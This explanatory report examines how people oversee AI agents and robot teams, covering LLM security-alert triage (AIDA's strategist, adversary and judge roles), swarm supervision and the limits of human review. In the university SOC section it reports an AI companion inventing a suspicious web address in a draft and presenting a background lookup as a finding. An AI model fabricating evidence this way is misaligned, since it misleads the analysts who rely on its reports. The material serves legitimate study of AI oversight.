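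| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search, up to five | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority decision | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own decision and revises it | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, answers its own checking questions and revises | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, did best. Chain-of-Verification did worst, although it processed more than six times as much text. The methods often missed different alerts, and 199 of the 225 were escalated by at least one method. But a SOC that escalated an alert whenever any of the five methods did would also have escalated 143 harmless ones.

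These figures count individual alerts, all 225 of which belong to one campaign. An analyst who received the 134 that Direct-Prompt escalated would surely have noticed the campaign. The miss rate matters more when a careful intruder sets off only one or two alerts.

### Why the agents missed attacks

The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. When none of ReAct's searches found any records, it closed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. Across the five methods, investigations that found nothing led to 937 correct closures and 211 wrong ones, an accuracy of 82%. But 82% of all the alerts were harmless, so an agent that closed every alert without searching would have been right just as often.

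ReAct did worse than Direct-Prompt overall largely because it ended up with no records more often. On the 120 attack alerts for which both found records, they made similar decisions, with Direct-Prompt escalating 85 and ReAct 79. Alerts with few related records may also be harder.

An empty search result is useful evidence only if it is more likely under one explanation than another. A search for failed sign-ins on machine H might find nothing whether H has malware or is checking for updates. But if, as assumed earlier, an installation record exists in 95% of update cases and 5% of malware cases, finding no such record in a complete log raises the chance of malware from 50% to 95%, so an agent would be wrong to treat that result as reassuring.

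Asking the model to review its own work made the results worse. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and changed 132. Self-Refine mostly made the model more likely to classify alerts as attacks, and false alarms rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification reduced the number of attack alerts caught from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the model had found no new record, so it was mostly reinterpreting the evidence it already had.

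The agents also searched no harder before closing an alert than before escalating it, although nobody checks the decision to close. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing and 1.24 before escalating, and three other methods showed the same pattern. This overlaps with the problem of empty searches, since an agent that closes alerts when it finds nothing will have fewer successful searches before closing.

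### How AIDA works

The remedy that Tsegai and colleagues propose is called AIDA, and it works in rounds:

1. A language model called the Strategist requests up to five searches. An ordinary program, the Executor, runs them and writes the results in a ledger. The ledger accepts new entries but never changes old ones, and it distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed.
2. The Strategist commits to a conclusion and cites the ledger entries that support it.
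3. The Adversary receives the conclusion and the evidence, but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the conclusion, or for missing evidence that could change it.
4. The Judge reads all of this and either decides or orders another round, naming the evidence to look for. It must decide by the third round.

Committing to a conclusion gives the Adversary a definite claim to challenge. Withholding the private reasoning is meant to keep the Adversary from adopting the same framing, as a model does when it reviews its own work. Unlike the debaters in the hidden-story experiments, the Adversary can't search the source itself, so it can only point out what is missing.

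The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To close one, it needs evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing. The stricter rule for closing makes sense because missing an attack does far more harm than escalating needlessly. If a needless escalation wastes one hour and a missed attack wastes 1,000, the SOC should escalate any alert with more than about one chance in 1,000 of being an attack.

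One alert concerned a successful sign-in to an email account. The Strategist found seven such sign-ins from the same internal address within three minutes and was 95% confident that this was an attack. The Adversary objected that there were no failed sign-ins or outside addresses, and that an email program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

But nobody checked whether an email program was responsible, and an intruder with a stolen password on an infected machine could leave the same records. None of the sample's 433 alerts from this sign-in rule came from the attack, so closing one could never count as a mistake, however weak the argument.

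### What the adversary and the judge added

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and raised 12 false alarms. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, while a perfect system would have escalated 18.0%. Reviewing each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time closing a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated. It never escalated an attack alert that the Strategist had wrongly dismissed. Using the Strategist's conclusions alone would therefore have missed the same 7 attack alerts and raised 43 false alarms instead of 12. The entire drop from 91 missed attack alerts to 7 came before the Adversary reviewed anything.

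The Strategist's instructions probably explain much of that improvement. They tell it to treat closing an alert as the riskier decision and to try other searches when the first ones find little. They also warn that the alert itself may be the only evidence of a scan. The researchers refined the instructions for all the roles on 170 other alerts from the same four days. They don't report giving the same advice to the five earlier methods, so Direct-Prompt might have done nearly as well with it.

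A further test on 300 alerts, 54 of them from the attack, compared versions of the system with some roles removed.

| Who makes the final decision | Attack alerts missed, of 54 | False alarms, of 246 |
|---|---|---|
| The Strategist alone | 4 | 5 |
| The Adversary, with no Judge | 3 | 9 |
| The Judge, with no Adversary | 2 | 4 |
| The Judge, after the Adversary's challenge | 4 | 1 |

Removing the Judge lowered the F1 score from 0.952 to 0.895, the only statistically significant effect among the three removals. An AI whose job is to find fault seems a poor choice to make the final decision. The test doesn't show that the Adversary helps, since the system did almost as well without it while using less than half as much text.

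All the roles ran on the same model, so they could share blind spots. In a second recording, AIDA missed one of 20 attack alerts. The Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in the attack and found nothing except the original alert. The Strategist, the Adversary and the Judge then all agreed to close the alert.

AIDA's performance also depends heavily on the model that runs it. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, matched GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts with an F1 score of 0.952. The larger GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.717, and the older Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.098. GPT-4.1 is now well behind the best models, and the study didn't test the five simpler methods on a newer model, so it doesn't show whether current models still make the same mistakes.

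### Two rules that beat the system

ALERT-BENCH has a more basic weakness. According to the paper's breakdown, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules for requests that a web server rejected. Neither rule fired on harmless activity. An analyst who escalated every alert from those two rules and closed everything else would have missed 5 attack alerts and raised no false alarms, fewer of each than AIDA.

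This shortcut relies on knowing the answers, which AIDA did not have. It would also fail at any company where broken links or badly written software set off the same rules. But it shows that the test seldom required an agent to tell an attack from harmless activity that looked like one. Nearly all the harmless alerts came from four other rules, mostly for successful email sign-ins, encrypted connections and generic network events. AIDA caught only one of the five alerts from other stages of the attack, though five is too few to support a conclusion.

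Other work suggests comparing AI agents with simple alternatives. In *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, Rieger, Shah and colleagues found that a basic statistical classifier had a higher F1 score than any language model they tested.

The share of attacks in the test was also unrealistically high. About 18% of the alerts came from the attack, compared with about one in 10,000 in the SOC that Yang and colleagues studied. The table applies the base-rate formula to both shares, assuming that each system's error rates stay the same.

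| System | Attack alerts missed | False-alarm rate | Precision in the test | Precision if 1 alert in 10,000 is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 40.4% | 0.1% | 99% | 5.7% |
| AIDA's Strategist, before review | 3.1% | 4.2% | 84% | 0.2% |
| AIDA | 3.1% | 1.2% | 95% | 0.8% |

AIDA could be a great help even though more than 99% of the alerts it escalated would be false alarms. Out of 24,000 alerts a day, it would escalate about 284, including two or three from real attacks. At 12 alerts an hour, three analysts could read the escalated alerts, while reading all 24,000 would take 250, though escalated alerts probably need more than five minutes each. The Adversary and the Judge help by reducing false alarms. Without them, analysts would have about 1,000 alerts a day to read. AIDA would wrongly close an alert from a real attack about once every two weeks.

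Direct-Prompt would escalate only about 25 alerts a day but would close a real one almost every day. Its 5.7% is very uncertain because it rests on a single false alarm. To show that a false-alarm rate is as low as one in 10,000, researchers would need to test about 30,000 harmless alerts without a mistake. With a false-alarm rate that low, about half of the escalated alerts would be real.

### Other tests of AI triage

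Newer models have done well on an easier version of the task. Jajodia and colleagues gave models a recording of the relevant network traffic along with each alert, so the models didn't have to decide where to look. GPT-5 recognised 52 of 55 attack alerts and raised no false alarms on 80 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 54 but raised 7 false alarms. Because the test included only 80 harmless alerts, GPT-5's true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%.

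More realistic tests have produced many more false alarms. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) recreated patterns from real security incidents in Amazon's cloud and tested an Amazon agent on 794 cases. The agent missed 14 of 475 attacks (3%) and escalated 85 of 319 harmless cases (27%). The paper's separate results for each type of attack imply about 100 harmless cases escalated, rather than 85. The researchers estimate that experienced analysts miss 10% to 15% of attacks and escalate 20% to 30% of harmless cases, so the agent missed fewer attacks with a similar rate of false alarms.

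Begimher and colleagues also checked whether the agent found evidence that wasn't in the alert. In the attack cases, it found about 42% of the additional facts that experts expected. An agent can therefore reach the right verdict after a partial investigation, and an overseer who relied on its report would miss more than half of those facts.

*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) extended the stricter rule for closing alerts. For each of four kinds of alert from a working SOC, software revised an agent's written instructions until the agent missed none of the threats among 100 past alerts. The researchers then tested each set of instructions on 150 later alerts. The agent again missed no threats in three of the four kinds, but it caught only 81% of those involving suspicious programs running on a machine. Its caution also led it to escalate about half of the harmless cases for one kind of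 alert about stolen credentials.

That study treated the analysts' decisions as the correct answers, so an attack that an analyst wrongly closed would count as harmless. Systems that learn from analysts have the same problem. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes one such system.

Dividing the work among several agents can help even without an adversary. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) uses separate agents to classify an alert, gather evidence and reach a verdict. On investigations recorded in real SOCs, the reported false-positive rate fell from 24.9% with a single agent to 14.2%, while the typical time per alert rose from 45 to 152 seconds. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) found in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* that a set sequence of searches, summary and verdict was much more accurate than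 asking the same model directly. But they tested it on only two half-hour periods of logs, one with an attack and one without, so the result may not extend to other attacks.

There is little evidence from live use. Security Arsenal's *Elastic's Agentic SOC* (2026) reports that the software company Elastic raised the accuracy of AI triage in its own security team from about 60% to 92%. This is a security vendor's second-hand account, and overall accuracy doesn't show how many alerts about real attacks the system closed. In a thesis by Zane, analysts were satisfied with 90% of an agent's 60 investigations, but they could be satisfied with a clear report that reached the wrong conclusion.

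Missed attacks are hard to measure in a working SOC. At the rates above, only about one in 320,000 of the alerts that AIDA closed would come from an attack. Analysts who rechecked 1,000 randomly chosen closed alerts would almost certainly find no attacks, whether the system missed 3% of them or 30%. Planting known attacks among the alerts, as Pistillo and colleagues propose for agents' work, would be much more informative.

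### Machine H before the judge

Suppose AIDA reviews the decision to cut off H. The Strategist concludes that H has malware, citing the 360 regular contacts. The Adversary objects that an update check would leave the same records and that nobody has looked for an installation. The Judge has neither concrete evidence of malware nor a confirmed harmless explanation, so it orders another round and asks for the installation record. The Executor finds the entry for 01:58, and the Judge can reconnect H.

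That is how the design should work, but the main experiment never tested the crucial step of asking for more evidence, because the Judge, with GPT-4.1, decided all 1,247 cases in the first round. In the email case, it accepted a plausible harmless explanation that nobody had confirmed. If it did the same here, it might reconnect H because the traffic was consistent with an update check, even if H had malware.

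The rule for escalating alerts also doesn't transfer directly to disconnecting machines. An unnecessary escalation takes some of an analyst's time, while an unnecessary disconnection makes H's user lose two days of work. If that is 16 hours and a missed infection again counts as 1,000 hours lost, the agent should disconnect H only when the chance of malware exceeds about 1.6%, compared with 0.1% for escalating. Between those two figures, it should leave H connected and escalate the case.

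If the Executor had no access to the installation log, the Judge would still have to choose a verdict by the third round. The overseer could then notice from the ledger that the installation log had not been searched. Tsegai and colleagues have not yet tested whether analysts would use the ledger this way.

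## Supervising many robots at once

An analyst can usually judge security alerts one at a time, but a team of robots is harder to judge in pieces. An overseer could watch one robot on camera, understand exactly what it was doing, and still not know what the team was doing. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, US civil rules allow a person to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver. Companies and armed forces, however, want one person to supervise dozens or hundreds.

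### Why watching each robot isn't enough

A robot team's positions, tasks, faults and next moves all change together. If one drone's battery runs low, another may take over its task and cross the path of a third. Ten robots form 45 pairs that could collide, and 100 robots form 4,950. If an overseer checks 100 robots one at a time, for ten seconds each, her information about the first is more than 16 minutes old by the time she finishes.

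Group behaviour can also arise from rules that each robot follows locally, with no overall plan for anyone to inspect. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025), people guided 20 simulated robots that were searching for the source of a signal. Each robot moved partly towards the best position that it or its neighbours had found. If one robot's sensor reads far too high, its neighbours will head towards it, and others may follow them. The followers are all working correctly, so each of their logs looks normal, and the mistake shows only in the pattern across the team.

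### What a group display can hide

Suppose ten robots are searching along a line and a display shows their average position. If all ten are at 0, the average is 0. If five are at −50 and five at +50, the average is still 0, although no robot is near 0.

Adding a measure of spread helps here, because the standard deviation is 0 for the first arrangement and 50 for the second. But a third arrangement, with eight robots at 0, one at −112 and one at +112, also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 50. A map would distinguish all three, but it wouldn't show where the robots will go next.

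Wattearachchi and colleagues scored participants by the distance from the target to the average position of the robots still working. A participant could therefore get a perfect score with robots that surrounded the target without reaching it. Losing robots could also improve the score. If five robots are at the target and five are stuck at one spot 50 metres away, the average position is 25 metres from the target. If the stuck robots then break down, the distance falls to zero.

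### Neglect time and fan-out

Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it working properly again. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, is usually estimated as

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone can work alone for 270 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 270/30 + 1 = 10. The operator deals with the other nine drones in 270 seconds and returns to the first just as it needs attention again.

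This assumes that the drones need help one after another and that she understands each problem immediately. If she needs ten more seconds each time to work out what is happening, the fan-out falls to 7.75, or seven whole drones. If all ten lose their satellite positioning at once, the last one waits four and a half minutes for help. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) points out that fan-out has no fixed value, because it depends on the task, the controls and how the robots behave.

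### What operators know as the team grows

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested a headset display that shows a fleet of drones above a miniature 3D city. Six experienced pilots supervised simulated drones inspecting five buildings. They had seven minutes with each fleet size and could take over a drone or change its route. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked the pilots what was happening and what would happen next.

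| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The pilots still had a fair idea of how the mission was going but lost track of which drones were in trouble. Xu and colleagues estimate an upper bound of 10.6 on fan-out, the number of drones one operator can handle at once, and consider five to ten practical. But most of the decline in the pilots' awareness of drone status came as the number rose from five to ten, so an operator may be able to keep ten drones busy without knowing their condition. One pilot called five comfortable and ten "pushing it", and would fly 15 only in a simulator.

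The fall in output per drone is weaker evidence of overload. Fifteen drones covered about 482 of the 532 inspection points, so they may have been running out of points to inspect. With only six pilots, all the averages are uncertain.

Hunt and colleagues tested a much simpler skill. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones in four colours, and asked which colour of drone had vanished partway through. When the number of drones fell slightly, people tended to report at least as much workload as when it stayed the same. This effect disappeared when the number changed by eight or more, but large increases made people less accurate. Software could easily report a missing drone, so the result matters mainly for things that only a person would notice.

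In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025), 31 people used a tablet to mark dangerous areas and push groups of robots away from trouble. More than half the robots reached the target in nearly 67% of tasks, and more than half were still working at the end in nearly 94%. The robots could also search on their own, so these figures don't show how much the people contributed.

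People who correctly answered more questions about the robots tended to bring them closer to the target (the correlation between correct answers and distance was −0.61). The researchers used the second of two attempts for this analysis partly because more of its correlations were significant, which makes the result less convincing.

They also write that people with better measured awareness rated their own awareness higher, but the correlation they give is −0.51. Either the sign is a misprint or people with better awareness tended to rate themselves lower. The students in the control-room experiment also showed a gap between measured and self-rated awareness, so an overseer's confidence is a poor guide to what she knows.

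### One commander and 100 robots

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran field exercises with large teams of flying and ground robots at army training sites built to resemble towns. In the final exercise, one person commanded a swarm of 100. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that the commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but that the commander completed the missions. Adams told Mobility Engineering Technology that the overload lasted only a few minutes at a time. A second team aimed to have one operator command more than 150 vehicles, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023).

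*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) explains that the commander loaded a mission plan, launched all or part of it, and followed the swarm on a virtual-reality display. Oregon State University compares the commander, who didn't steer the robots, to an American football quarterback, who chooses a play and makes small adjustments. The robots' route-planning software included some randomness, so different vehicles could find different paths to the same objective, and approving a plan didn't mean approving each robot's route.

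These trials show that one person can direct 100 robots through a mission, but they are much weaker evidence that the person would notice if five of the robots were doing the wrong thing. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes an underground exploration contest that involved smaller fleets and allowed each team one human supervisor. One team designed its robots to need very little human help, but in the first field deployment the supervisor found that they sometimes misidentified objects or reported them in the wrong place. The supervisor's workload then rose substantially as the fleet grew, until better tools reduced it.

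### Pilots at a delivery company

Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) came closer to the conditions of a working fleet in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*. Six pilots employed by Wing, a drone delivery company, used Wing's interface to supervise simulated deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth. Each pilot worked for an hour with about 30 drones in the air, then for another hour with an average of 76.

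The researchers also modelled the workload of watching n drones as

w = a(1 + 0.5 ln n)

where a is the workload for one drone. Going from 30 drones to 76 raises this by only about 17%, because a person scanning a screen doesn't need a fixed amount of extra effort for each drone. With other duties added, the model predicted overload in both sessions. Measurements from body sensors instead put the pilots' workload in the normal range, with no significant rise for the larger fleet. Pilots answered 93% of questions about the situation correctly with the smaller fleet and 96% with the larger one.

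Adams and colleagues go too far in concluding that these results debunk the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse. All six pilots supervised the larger fleet second, when they had already practised. The questions were also easy. Two of the three in each ten-minute period asked whether the pilot expected to change the system's status or operation soon, and the right answer was nearly always no.

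The main exception came when a text display changed to show bad weather and the pilots were supposed to pause deliveries. In the first session, four of the six had not reacted after about two minutes, and three still hadn't after more than five. The pilots had known a weather update was due. Most did better in the second session, probably because they had learned what to look for.

The pilots' job also explains much of the difference from the inspection study. Wing's drones handled deliveries by themselves, and the pilots spent most of their time watching for crewed aircraft. A drone that almost never needs individual attention has a very long neglect time, so its fan-out is large. But a large fan-out is little evidence of whether a pilot could notice that one of 76 drones was behaving strangely.

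### Turning a plan into steps

Instead of following every robot, an overseer could follow whether the team is keeping to stated rules. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, built a system that does this with linear temporal logic, a notation for what must happen and in what order. In this notation, □ means "always", ◇ means "now or later", → means "if, then" and ∧ means "and". A simplified version of one of their rules for a chemical plant is

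□(damaged tank → ◇(inspect ∧ ◇(cool ∧ ◇repair)))

Whenever the robots find a damaged tank, they must inspect it, cool it and repair it, in that order.

Software turns the rule into an automaton, a diagram of states joined by permitted steps. Three steps remain when the robots find the tank, two after the inspection, and none after the repair. The overseer can watch this number fall without following the robots involved. If no permitted path leads to completion, the software can report that the plan has failed.

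In the example, experts based the rules on written emergency plans. A language model then breaks each task into smaller ones, such as fetching water and spraying it, and a scheduling program assigns them to robots. People can correct mistakes in what the robots detect, revise the language model's plans and reassign tasks.

In simulated emergencies, the system completed 96% of tasks, compared with 76% for the best earlier method. In one 11-minute mission, 40 robots handled 41 tasks. The operator performed 140 actions on the interface, about one every five seconds, although Chen and colleagues describe the operator's involvement as sparse. In a test with real hardware, three operators supervised eight robots, which completed all eight tasks.

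When the researchers removed the operators' checks, the average score for plan quality fell from 9.8 to 5.9, and the number of finished tasks fell from about 98 to 57.

### The study with 18 volunteers

Chen and colleagues also asked 18 volunteers, three of whom had relevant professional expertise, to plan missions by hand and with the system. Each worked through three scenarios of increasing difficulty. With the system, the average number of interactions fell from 3.49 to 0.79, and the non-experts' planning time fell from 101 to 48 seconds. Average plan quality rose from 7.9 to 9.0. Experts intervened more often than non-experts when using the system (1.1 times on average, compared with 0.3) and produced better plans.

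The paper's abstract says the system lowered "physiological stress" by 49%, but that figure comes from a workload questionnaire. The volunteers also wore sensors for heart rate and sweating, and the paper's discussion of those measurements gives a much smaller reduction in stress, 11.2%.

Planning by hand is a weak comparison for judging the value of temporal logic, because the system also included a language model and a scheduler. Any good planning software might have saved much of the same work. The study measured how easily people made plans, not whether the automaton display helped them notice a bad plan or a failed robot, which would be more useful for an overseer to know.

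### Which properties of a team fit the notation

Temporal logic works well for specifying the order of events, things that must never happen and required responses, but it is less suited to probabilities and matters of judgement.

| Property of the team | Can temporal logic state it? |
|---|---|
| No robot repairs a tank before one has inspected it | Yes |
| The robots respond to every fire they detect | Yes, but "now or later" sets no deadline |
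| At least one robot is always within 10 metres of position 0 | Yes, if software calculates the distances |
| The robots reach each injured person within five minutes | Only by counting time steps or using a version with clock times |
| The team has a 90% chance of finishing before dark | Not without adding probabilities |
| The team searched the most promising area first | Not until someone defines "promising" |

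The rule about position 0 distinguishes the two arrangements of ten robots that have the same average. It is true when all ten are at 0 and false when they are split between −50 and +50. But someone has to think of the rule first, as with other checkable claims.

The rule also has to be right. With U for "until" and ∨ for "or", the formula that Chen and colleagues publish for the chemical plant includes the requirement

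□((trapped person ∨ poisoned person) U (rescue ∧ monitor))

Taken literally, the formula requires that at every moment someone is trapped or poisoned, or a rescue is under way. The team would break the rule as soon as everyone was safe and the rescue had ended. The researchers presumably meant the rule to apply only while someone needs help. Checking a plan against the formula wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the check treats the formula as correct.

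Even a correct rule depends on accurate reports from the robots. If a robot wrongly reports that it has repaired the tank, the automaton moves to its final state and the display shows the task as complete. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their planning assumes robots act reliably and stay in constant contact. A second robot with its own camera could check the repair, provided the first robot can't alter what the second one sends.

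## What human reviewers do with the evidence

When a robot reports that it has repaired a tank, the operator can approve the report with one click or check it by reading the robot's log. To detect a mistake caused by a faulty sensor, she would need other evidence, such as a second robot's camera. An organisation can therefore have people who approve and check an agent's work but no one who could tell that it was wrong.

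Zhu and Cai give the example of a user who approves a high-level plan and so can't catch a wrong value in one of the commands that carry it out. They recommend measuring how often overseers detect errors, how well they intervene, and how much time and mental effort this takes, none of which can be inferred from the presence of an approval button.

### What checking costs

An AI-written report saves an analyst no time if checking it takes as long as writing it herself. She then has a reason to stop using the AI or to stop checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how much checking is worthwhile.

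Suppose a draft contains an error with probability q. If there is one, finding it takes κ minutes on average and fixing it takes R minutes. If she misses it, someone loses c minutes later. The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about q/κ, and each error she finds saves c − R minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if q is above the threshold

q† = κ / (c − R)

Above the threshold, the best checking time is κ × ln(q/q†) minutes. By then, the chance that she has missed an error in the draft has fallen to q†.

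In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to fix and 600 to deal with later, so the threshold is 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain errors, she should check each draft for about 12 minutes, and if 2% do, for about 4. Either way, 0.85% of drafts end up with an undetected error. A better AI saves her time, but the finished work becomes more accurate only once fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain errors and she can stop checking.

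Too much trust wastes time in this model. If the true error rate is 10% but the reviewer believes it is 1%, she will check for only 50 seconds, and 8.5% of drafts will still contain errors. She saves about 12 minutes a draft, but missed errors waste more time than that in total, leaving everyone 33.5 minutes worse off per draft.

Lijo tested part of the model with an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing nine figures each. When its instructions gave an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures than when it had the true rate, and it missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Human reviewers may behave differently.

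Some errors also take more work to find than others. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) describes early checks that catch obvious mistakes and deeper ones that require redoing the calculation, consulting outside sources or asking an expert. With telemetry, the deeper checks can be very slow. If finding an error took ten hours on average in Lijo's example, checking would not be worthwhile even if every draft were wrong. The formula also applies only if enough time will reveal any error, which isn't true of machine H's connection records.

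### An AI companion in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes what analysts did with AI-written reports on real alerts. During 14 months of fieldwork at a large university's security operations center, two doctoral students worked regular shifts as analysts and built an AI companion based on what they learned. The Companion starts from a ticket, the record of an alert that an analyst must resolve. It searches the logs, identifies the machine and its owner, looks up outside addresses in security databases and drafts a report. It can't change any of these systems. An analyst decides what to do and files the final report.

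In the last four months, other experienced analysts could choose to use the Companion. The researchers compared its drafts with the filed reports for 108 tickets. Six analysts handled these tickets, and three of the six handled 100 of them.

The analysts kept some or all of the Companion's text in 98 tickets (91%), its verdict in 72 (67%) and its recommendation in 74 (69%). They tended to either keep a draft almost whole or rewrite it. In 59 tickets they kept at least 95% of the draft, by the researchers' similarity score. In the 34 tickets where they did not keep the recommendation, they chose no action instead, usually while keeping the investigation that led to the recommendation. They therefore accepted the AI's judgement less often than the share of text they reused suggests.

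The table compares the verdicts. Some of its entries follow from totals in the paper.

| Companion's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst left as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The researchers consider only one of the seven outright conflicts a clear error by the Companion. The other six were matters of judgement. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, and the analyst saw no reason to call it malicious.

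With the Companion, one of the three main users closed tickets in a median of 9.9 minutes, compared with their own estimate of 10 to 20 minutes by hand. Another took 7.6 minutes, compared with an estimate of about 15. The third took 20.6 minutes, compared with estimates of 8 for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The researchers estimated a time saving of 30% to 50%, but nobody timed comparable tickets without the Companion.

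The study measured how analysts used the drafts, not whether the verdicts were right. Analysts read the Companion's reasoning before deciding, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm that reasoning. They also chose which tickets to give the Companion, and may have picked ones they expected it to handle well.

### Why screenshots may have changed adoption

At first, the Companion reported what it found in other systems as text. Analysts were reluctant to rely on these reports even when they were correct, and one insisted on repeating the searches by hand. They had good reason, because in a language model's description, an invented search result looks just like a real one.

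On 28 May 2026 the researchers added screenshots. Whenever the Companion looked something up, separate software opened the corresponding page and captured it. The model could produce only text, so it couldn't have made the screenshots itself. Analysts already attached such screenshots to their own reports. They could now confirm a result at a glance without repeating the search.

Analysts used the Companion on only three tickets in the four weeks before the change and on the other 105 in the nine weeks after it. They kept at least one of its screenshots in 95 of those 105. The median share of the draft that analysts kept rose from 50% to 96.7%.

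Three tickets are too few to prove that screenshots caused the increase. The median of three is the middle ticket, and at least 95% of the draft had already been kept in one of the others. The growth in use is more striking, but over the same period analysts gained experience and wrote their own instructions for the Companion. Tickets with their instructions had a median reuse of 98.2%, compared with 69.8% for the original instructions. There was also no comparison group that continued without screenshots.

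A screenshot also shows only what a source displayed, not whether it was relevant. The Companion made its one clear error of judgement when an alert included a link about a known malware file as background. It looked up the file and reported it as though someone had found it on the machine. A screenshot of that lookup would be genuine, but it would not be evidence about the machine.

Another draft named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding, but the analyst asked where the address had come from and discovered that it was made up. The researchers recorded no other fabrications.

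### What only local knowledge could settle

Analysts changed 26 tickets from uncertain to benign, and in each they deleted the Companion's statement of uncertainty. Fifteen of these tickets concerned Cloudflare tunnels, which let people on the internet reach a computer inside a private network. Intruders use them to control machines, but students also set them up for ordinary projects. The analysts knew that student tunnels were common at their university, but none of the Companion's tools contained that information.

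*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar example from a SOC manager. A language model kept flagging large encrypted transfers at night as possible data theft, when they were the company's scheduled backups. A list of scheduled backups would solve that problem, but much local knowledge isn't written down.

Knowing that most tunnels are harmless doesn't show that a particular one is. If an intruder had set up one of the 15, an analyst might have closed that ticket for the same reason as the others. Deleting the uncertainty then keeps later readers from knowing that nobody confirmed who owned the tunnel. A better report might read "probably a student's tunnel, owner not contacted".

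Analysts could tell the Companion about local conditions, and one told it that nothing under the university's web domain was malicious. This would prevent some false alarms, but it would also lead the Companion to overlook a university machine that an intruder had taken over. Like the exclusions in Sigma rules, such instructions need review after the person who wrote them has left.

### Confident reviewers who missed defects

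Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, directly measured whether reviewers detected defects when they could read everything. They asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had a "silent" defect that the checks missed in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

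Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). They missed the other 43, but in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in their solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. After seeing their results, participants fixed more defects in the second round (51%, up from 28%), but their confidence still wasn't a reliable sign of whether they had succeeded.

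People usually did some checking. In 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond the supplied checks, but many of their efforts couldn't have exposed the defect:

| What the participant did | Cases, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
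| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the remaining two defects in other ways. The choice of test mattered in one task, where the agent's billing program ignored refunds it was supposed to subtract. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should come to zero, but running the supplied example again would not.

For machine H, counting the 360 contacts is like rerunning the supplied example, and checking the installation record is like running the refund test. Participants in the experiment could run any test they liked on a few lines of code, but an overseer of telemetry may not have access to the record she needs.

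The time a participant spent on a silent defect was a better guide than their confidence to whether they had fixed it. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. A participant's rating of their own thoroughness was also somewhat informative when compared with that person's usual ratings. The 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed.

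A visible failure may make reviewers more careful, but perhaps not for long. Reviewers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence of how quickly caution fades.

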